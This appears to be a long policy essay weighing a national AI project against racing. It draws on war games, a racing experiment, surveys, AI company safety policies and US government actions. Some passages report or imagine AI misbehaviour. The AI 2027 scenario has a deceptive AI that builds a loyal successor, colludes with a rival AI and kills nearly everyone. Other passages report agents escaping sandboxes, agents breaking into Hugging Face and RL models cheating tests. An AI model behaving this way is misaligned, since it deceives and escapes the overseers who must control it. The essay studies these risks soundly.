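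The atomic race had a clear finish, because the first test, in July 1945, left no doubt that the bomb worked. Some of Rotblat's colleagues put off thinking about the bomb's use until after that test. Superintelligence may not arrive at such a clear moment, so people who plan to object when it arrives may never find the right time. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons do little for a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack. They see no such plateau for AI, so states have less reason to stop racing.

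The last difference is how dangerous the product itself is. Tooze notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but that only the hydrogen bomb, in the 1950s, threatened humanity as a whole. The project's physicists worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it would not, and the physics was simple enough for them to trust the answer. No one can yet make a similarly reliable calculation about losing control of a superintelligence.

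## What war games, scenarios and surveys show

Hundreds of people have played war games in which they face versions of a choice no president has yet had to make: whether to pause work on superintelligence and risk letting a rival catch up. Officials, researchers and company staff play the decision-makers and must act with little time and poor information. The games can reveal pressures that a mathematical model leaves out, but they can't show how likely an outcome is, because the designers decide what the players know, which moves they may make and often what happens next.

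### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about an AI race. Four teams usually play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, and its creators find it more instructive in person than online.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Weak cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

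In this game, separate teams play a government and its companies, so to start a national project the government's players have to persuade or force the companies' players to join. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that corporate and national interests were hard to align.

These findings come from facilitators' experience, which is better for spotting patterns than for measuring how common they are. Some findings also depend heavily on the game's rules. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list rapid, transformative change in AI among their insights, but the designers largely choose how fast AI can improve in the game. The difficulty of keeping agreements is more informative because it depended on how the players treated each other.

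### A Chinese moonshot

RAND runs shorter exercises, of about two hours, in which players advise the US president during a crisis. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in its first year and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players per two-hour session. He describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND has since run hundreds of these simulations, according to its page on the "Day After" AGI games.

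*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), written after six game sessions, describes Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a national project. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

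Players disagreed about how to respond, mainly because they disagreed about how much the first country to build AGI would gain and how great the dangers were. Those who expected that country to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive measures, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. These beliefs also determine whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, so the exercise supports the models' choice of variables but not any particular values for them.

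Faced with a rival's crash programme, players mostly looked for ways to speed up the domestic race. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and saw an opportunity to give companies access to sensitive or classified data. None of these measures would merge the companies. Players also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, since both the Chinese deadline and the American company's announcement might have been wrong.

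The exercise is limited as evidence about a national project. Everyone plays an American adviser, so nobody has to decide how Beijing would respond to an American takeover of the companies. The scenario also begins with China already racing, so the United States cannot start the race by mistake. The investment figure meant to alarm players no longer looks exceptional, since Amazon alone plans to invest more than that in 2026.

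Other RAND exercises deal with different dangers. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In ten sessions with 119 participants, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) tested responses to an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials at a time play cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These exercises could show whether a government would cope with an AI disaster, but they don't compare a single project with several competing ones.

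### Games with an AI at the table

In its war games, the AI Futures Project, which later wrote Plan A, has one player act as the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a game he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, including at training its successors. Adler first rolled dice to determine how closely the AI's goals matched its developers'.

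The game is useless for estimating the chance of losing control, because its designers set the odds for the dice rolls. It can still show how human players treat an AI they depend on and may not be able to trust. It probably understates what such an AI could do, since, as Adler admits, a superintelligence would think of better plans than his. Human referees also have to judge on the spot whether an unusual move works, so two groups that try the same thing may get different results.

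### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project developed using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China brings its AI research under state direction and starts moving its chips to one huge site. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model. By that autumn OpenBrain's latest AI does nearly all the company's research, and staff find signs that it has been deceiving them.

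A committee of government officials and company leaders then has to decide whether to keep using that AI, with DeepCent only about two months behind. The scenario has two endings:

- In the "race" ending, the committee carries on after superficial fixes. The American AI designs a successor loyal to itself, makes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and eventually kills nearly everyone.
- In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts the AI down and returns to older, more transparent models. The president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. With a bigger lead and outside experts to help, the company builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

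The slowdown ending illustrates the case for a merger, since pooling computers allows more time for safety work. But the same committee is in charge in both endings, and its decision to stop comes before the merger. Centralised control therefore makes it possible for the committee to be careful but doesn't ensure that it will be. The merger also leaves a handful of people in command of the most powerful technology in history, which is the danger that worried Forethought most. And China's superintelligence helps the United States by secretly betraying its own government, which no American planner could count on.

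*AI 2027* is structured speculation. It presents its scenario as a best guess and recommends neither ending, so the contrast between the endings is not evidence that a merger would work. Another writer could just as easily write a scenario in which centralisation turns out differently. RAND's eight scenarios for a world with AGI, which Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises, include "The New '90s", in which centralised development strengthens the United States, and "Cold War 2", in which decentralised development strengthens China. In "The Corked Bottle", a major AI malfunction frightens several countries into stopping.

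By December 2026 the early predictions in *AI 2027* had a mixed record. The scenario was broadly right that AI would be doing much of the engineering at AI companies and that spending on data centres would be enormous. Its forecast that the stock market would rise by 30% in 2026 looks too optimistic after the autumn's fall in technology shares. It also predicted that China would merge its AI developers, which is the prediction most relevant to a national project, but China has announced no such merger. The boldest predictions are for 2027 and can't be checked yet, though the same group's later Plan A puts superintelligence at about 2030 if nobody delays it, about two years later than *AI 2027* did.

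### A race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han gave people a small financial stake in a race, whereas players in a war game lose nothing if their country is destroyed. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

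Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The more often players had chosen unsafe development, the higher the risk, up to a maximum that differed between three groups. From the second round on, they chose as follows:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

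Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. People's taste for gambling, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group did take more risks, but the researchers added that group later, and about two thirds of its members were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. Nationality alone did not predict choices, but the comparison is still less reliable than one between groups recruited together.

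The rules help explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses safety. If the other does too, they tie and each earns 59 units. If the other makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. One unsafe choice is therefore very profitable in every group, as long as the rival doesn't respond.

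Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. In the simplest analysis that accounts for the rival's last move, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. There is weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that of falling behind. When both players had just chosen safety, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is statistically significant only if the analysis also includes players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

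Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. If imitation does prove to be the stronger force, a government would gain more from letting its rival see it being careful than from getting further ahead. The game did not test a merger, because each race had exactly two players throughout. Recklessness in the game also endangered only the winner, whereas losing control of an AI could harm others too.

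### How dangerous researchers think AI is

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey on catastrophic risk, with more than 2,700 AI researchers. They asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

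Roussel and colleagues used 15% in their model because they think catastrophes short of extinction are more likely than extinction. At 15%, their example of two equal states becomes a trust dilemma once a catastrophe is about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. At 5%, the catastrophe has to be nine times as bad. A government could therefore accept the researchers' median estimate and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

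The survey's questions were also about advanced AI in general and didn't mention a race between states or a government in charge. Someone who answered 10% may have been assuming a race or may have expected cooperation, so the answers can't show how much of the risk a national project would remove. The respondents were AI researchers, who have no special knowledge of how governments behave in a crisis.

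### What the public wants

In polling by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this. The institute had published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. About 60% of the public backed the institute's call that year for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

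These majorities favour caution, but a person who wants proof of safety first could support a treaty, strict regulation or a government takeover. The 64% figure also doesn't show what Americans would want if China refused to wait. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, raised this objection to the statement, arguing that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. Some of the 64% would probably agree, and would then support racing in practice.

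### The odds of a government project

For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy how likely the US government is to lead the first project to build an AI that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast, assuming this happens in the United States by 2035. To count as the leader, the government must decide when training starts and stops and acquire the finished model to use as it sees fit.

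The average forecast was 34%. Experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. The overall average is far below Aschenbrenner's near certainty, but well above the 13% that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave to a similar question. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%.

Much of the 34% covers outcomes that could leave the domestic race running. Anderson-Samways and Delaney break it down into a government-led consortium of laboratories (14%), a single private contractor (9%), a government laboratory (4%), nationalisation of a company partway through the work (4%) and legal compulsion of a company (3%). Only the consortium would clearly bring leading developers together. In the other cases, the government could control the winning system while the remaining companies kept competing, so on these figures the chance of a national project that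 ends the domestic race may be closer to 14% than 34%.

Before forecasting, participants saw data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, such as the atomic bomb, but only 23% of earlier advances in AI. People who see superintelligence as a huge engineering project will therefore expect much more government control than those who see it as the next product from an AI company. Participants hardly changed their minds after three hours of discussion.

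Participants thought that fear of China might push the government to act, but that AI might advance too quickly for officials to organise a project in time. A tenfold increase in research speed might also attract so little attention that officials would not notice they had missed their chance. If the government did lead the project, participants estimated a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control it, the arrangement most likely to alarm a rival. Anderson-Samways and Delaney warn that even predicting such a project too confidently could lead other countries to start their own.

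## How AI companies have behaved under competition

Much of the domestic case for a merger assumes that companies neglect safety because their rivals are close behind. The models in which developers trade safety for speed predict this, but only the companies' records can show whether it happens. Written policies are the best evidence, because a company that wants to look responsible has no reason to invent an admission, published under its own name, that it might lower its standards because of a rival. Anonymous reports are weaker because outsiders can't question their sources.

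### What the companies' own rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Models with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

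The framework also allows OpenAI to change its own requirements in that field if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also find that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe model would raise the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

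That reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model already gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks, OpenAI achieves little by withholding the same instructions. But if two companies each run an independent 5% risk of losing control of a model, the second company's risk raises the chance of at least one such loss from 5% to almost 10%.

The last condition would prevent two companies from undercutting each other in turn, because only the more careful one could use the clause. The less careful one would still determine how far standards could fall. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

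A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's safeguard decisions without the clause, because the internal group that judges whether safeguards are good enough always considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave this risk.

Anthropic changed its rules more drastically in February 2026. Its earlier policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, came with a commitment to pause development. The company told Business Insider that it would no longer promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when they outpaced its safety measures. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

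Anthropic argues in its policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July version. Time reported that the company promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This makes the safety margin part of a company's rules, since Anthropic promises to delay only when it believes it has a lead. In a close race, two companies with the same rule could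 each decide that the other was ahead, and neither would have to delay.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to be more open about its decisions, including by publishing risk reports and getting outside reviews (Anthropic, 2026). Some staff wanted the change regardless of competition, because they thought the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. If other companies draw the same conclusion, agreements between rivals could also suffer, because they depend on each company expecting the others to keep them.

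### Shorter tests and missing documents

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had sharply cut the time it spent on safety reviews. The Financial Times had found that some testers got only days to examine a new model, while GPT-4's testers had months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper attributed the shorter testing times to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

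OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible, because computers can repeat thousands of standard questions in hours, and the company had begun releasing smaller improvements more often. But automated tests are best at finding problems someone has already thought of. A quick test would probably miss the kind of danger that took experts two months to notice.

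A year earlier, employees had made a similar complaint to the Washington Post. They said OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that a domestic rival influenced the date, though companies also set deadlines without pressure from rivals.

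Outsiders can more easily check whether a company published its safety documents late or not at all. Developers usually release a new model with a "system card" or "model card" that describes its risks and how they tested it. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its model card, and described the early version as experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. Without a card, outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped the tests or ran them and didn't publish the results.

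The Future of Life Institute has experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+, while five got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as people. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it may grade strictly. Still, companies in the same market got quite different grades, so competition can't be the only thing that determines how careful they are.

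The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the previous month. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, OpenAI could have moved the same people to other teams without reducing their work.

### Warnings from employees

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) adds that OpenAI's founders had set it up as a non-profit in 2015 because they distrusted the commercial approach of Google, which was then in the lead. Leike's signed warning deserves more weight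 than an anonymous one. But he blamed the company's priorities, and a company can prefer products to safety research because products make money, even without competitors.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

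OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can still escape from a company's computers. It can also help build its successor, so a company that releases nothing may still be racing. Rivals would also see less of that company's progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model.

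The report is good evidence that people inside two companies are alarmed, but not of how many are. It is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, because companies that cared only about winning customers would presumably have released the models already.

### Evidence of restraint

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic, which could have been first, released Claude the following March. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

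OpenAI has also accepted delays. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be the company's first with Critical hacking ability, and announced stronger monitoring and security. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it.

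OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that overhead applied to everything OpenAI ran, and the company quadrupled its computing power every year, it would fall about seven weeks behind a rival that did no such monitoring. That is nearly the whole lead in a field where companies are two months apart.

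OpenAI was rewriting the framework while Astra was approaching the Critical threshold. The 2025 version required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also said in that version that it expected to update the rules before any model reached the threshold, so the rewrite followed its plan. But a company has an obvious reason to make a safety standard achievable if it writes the standard when it already has a valuable model that must meet it.

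In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is the clearest case of a leading developer slowing down despite competition, though outsiders have no evidence beyond OpenAI's own statement that the pause hurt its competitive position.

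AI companies have also helped competitors find faults and disclosed some of their own. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, including unflattering ones. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published an account of the incident, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated it separately.

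### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

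The limits could loosen over time as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules because cautious ones would otherwise fall behind. They do not propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for cheating.

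OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. It adds that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. Its plan would therefore slow the race between companies while keeping several of them in it, which is nearly the opposite of a national project.

They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. They often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss, which ranks models in the same order.

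Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that later methods mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's scores back to GPT-3.5, while acknowledging that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Under the proposal, each company would promise not to pass a common limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

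A limit on perplexity has one important advantage over the limits on computing power in most proposed treaties. Better algorithms don't weaken it as they do a computing limit, because it applies to what the model has learned and not to how much computing power its training used.

OpenAI's own scores also show the weakness of a limit on perplexity. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress, including models that can reason step by step. Perplexity has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now.

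Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* finds that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held under a limit on pretraining, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer neatly to the leading companies, which would put much more effort into the other stages if they could no longer improve pretraining.

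### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks companies must prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but listed three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his reasons and figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

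One problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a worse capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

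A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. A model rewarded for passing a test may learn to cheat on it. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore leave companies with models that are slightly weaker but harder to control.

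Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A company could adjust how it trains a model to make the reported loss worse without making the model any weaker. Customers may notice when a company overstates a model's ability on an ordinary benchmark, but they wouldn't complain if it understated that ability to comply with a limit.

This matters because companies in a trust dilemma need assurance that the others are holding back. A figure gives no such assurance if a cheat and an honest company can both report it, so even a company that wants the limit may cheat for fear of being the only one that obeys it. Honest figures are also hard to compare because, as thezvi notes, scores depend on the test text and on how each company's software divides text into pieces. Outside auditors could set a common test, but they would need access to the actual model straight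 after pretraining, and companies guard that access closely.

Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they give companies more to argue about, especially when one figure is over the limit and another is below it. Neither company is a neutral judge, since a limit on any single measure favours whichever developer is stronger on the others.

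Both companies have at least revealed figures they used to keep secret, with Anthropic doing so twelve days after Pachocki. Competitors can evidently copy each other's openness as well as their haste. That openness would help if there were an enforceable limit, but without one, a company might learn from it that its rival is close and hurry, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### Whether rivalry is the cause

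AI companies have shown both haste and restraint, and factors other than competition could explain the haste. A company with no competitors would still save money by testing less and might still be unable to hire enough skilled testers. Its managers might also sincerely believe a model was safe when their critics did not.

| Evidence | Competitor named | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
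| OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards | Any frontier developer | A belief that safeguards achieve less once a rival has none |
| Anthropic's end to its pause commitment | "Competitors" in general | Weak regulation, and staff who thought the old rules distorted safety work |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Google, Meta and xAI | Automated tests and smaller, more frequent releases |
| No system card for GPT-4.1 | None | OpenAI's view that it was not a frontier model |
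| Leike's resignation | None | The higher profits from products |

Anthropic's revision comes closest to showing that rivalry was a cause, because the company itself cited competition as a reason for dropping a commitment. The revision shows that competition changed a promise, but not that Anthropic then trained a model it would otherwise have paused. Companies may also exaggerate the pressure from rivals, because blaming competitors sounds more respectable than admitting that a commitment was expensive.

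A better test would compare how a company behaves when a rival is close with how it behaves when it is safely ahead. The closest example is Anthropic, which held Claude back in 2022 and released it after ChatGPT appeared. The timing fits the theory, but by then Anthropic had also had several more months to test the model, and waiting could no longer prevent a race.

The rivals that the evidence identifies are all American. The reports of shortened testing involve competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and none of these cases depends on a Chinese company being close behind. A merger of the leading American developers would remove that pressure, but not the cost of monitoring or the shortage of testers. OpenAI's clause also covers both domestic and foreign developers. If a national project adopted the same rule, a Chinese laboratory that released a powerful model without safeguards could give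 the project a reason to weaken its own.

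## How the American and Chinese governments have behaved

Neither the American nor the Chinese government directs its country's leading AI developers or controls most of their computers, so neither is known to run a national project in the sense used here. Officials in both countries fund AI, buy it, regulate it and sometimes bully the companies that make it. Their use of these powers is better evidence of their plans than speeches about winning a race, which are easy to make.

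### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order of November 2025 called the Genesis Mission a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, did inherit the laboratories that built the bomb, but the mission's goal is much more modest. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the goal as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade, which would require a tenfold increase.

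The Department of Energy is building the American Science and Security Platform. According to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the platform connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. A physicist might use it to train a model on decades of accelerator results and then have the model propose the next experiment.

The projects are typical of a science ministry. In October 2026 the department announced twelve larger second-phase awards, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The announcement describes this work as "Super Intelligence" for science. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its demonstration fusion device, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of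 RNA structures fivefold, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive in space. The project on the list closest to a general system is a shared platform for designing and running particle accelerators.

The twelve awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each. In July the department also announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners. Amazon plans to invest in 2026 at a rate that would match all twelve awards in less than seven hours and the partners' commitments in about 32 hours. Unlike Groves with the atomic bomb, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to deny reports that his office is diverting money from other research to pay for it.

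In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to work with the national laboratories, but they still decide what to train and compete with each other. In August 2026 the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which would make little sense if the project were meant to keep its results from China.

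The mission could make a later national project easier to start, because it gives officials working relationships with every leading developer and some experience of running large AI systems. It also already does some of the diplomatic harm that a national project would. Officials in Beijing who read that Washington is pursuing "Super Intelligence" in the spirit of the Manhattan Project may take that description literally, even if the money goes to work such as geothermal wells.

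### Shares in the companies

Buying shares in companies would be less drastic than nationalising them, but it may give the American government little influence. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, a chipmaker, took no seat on its board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Trump said afterwards that he would make deals like that "all day long".

Sanders's call for the public to own half of the big AI companies goes much further. If the shares carried votes, the government could block any choice of directors, and with a few more votes from other shareholders it could choose them itself. Whether this would slow the companies down depends on what the government wanted from its shares. Because it would own half of each company, it would gain nothing when one took customers from another, so it would have a reason to stop them from racing. But its half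 of the profits would also give it a reason to let them race.

In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies because the country had at least five leading developers and others would replace any that failed. Sacks was discussing bailouts, not government shareholdings, but his reasoning also counts against a merger, because if the country's strength lies in having several developers, the government should not want to combine them.

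The disagreement is mainly about who should profit from AI and who should bear the losses. None of the three proposed that the government use its shares to build superintelligence, and the government has no controlling stake in any leading developer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose name suggests the kind of project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

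The Force has no budget and no legal authority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Several of its members can buy chips or give orders to companies in their main jobs, but the Force itself cannot. Its report is due after 120 days, in early February 2027. The report could recommend a national project, but the Force could not fund one.

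Ferguson's position shows how far the government is from managing the companies. He is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. He was also present when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Stan notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, and that they faced no consequences under the accord. The two companies own a large share of the computers that a national project would need.

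### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has treated one developer, Anthropic, much more harshly. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act or to label it a supply-chain risk. He chose the label, which restricts the use of a company's products in defence work.

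Anthropic sued. The government had made two designations under different laws, so two courts ruled on them, and they reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

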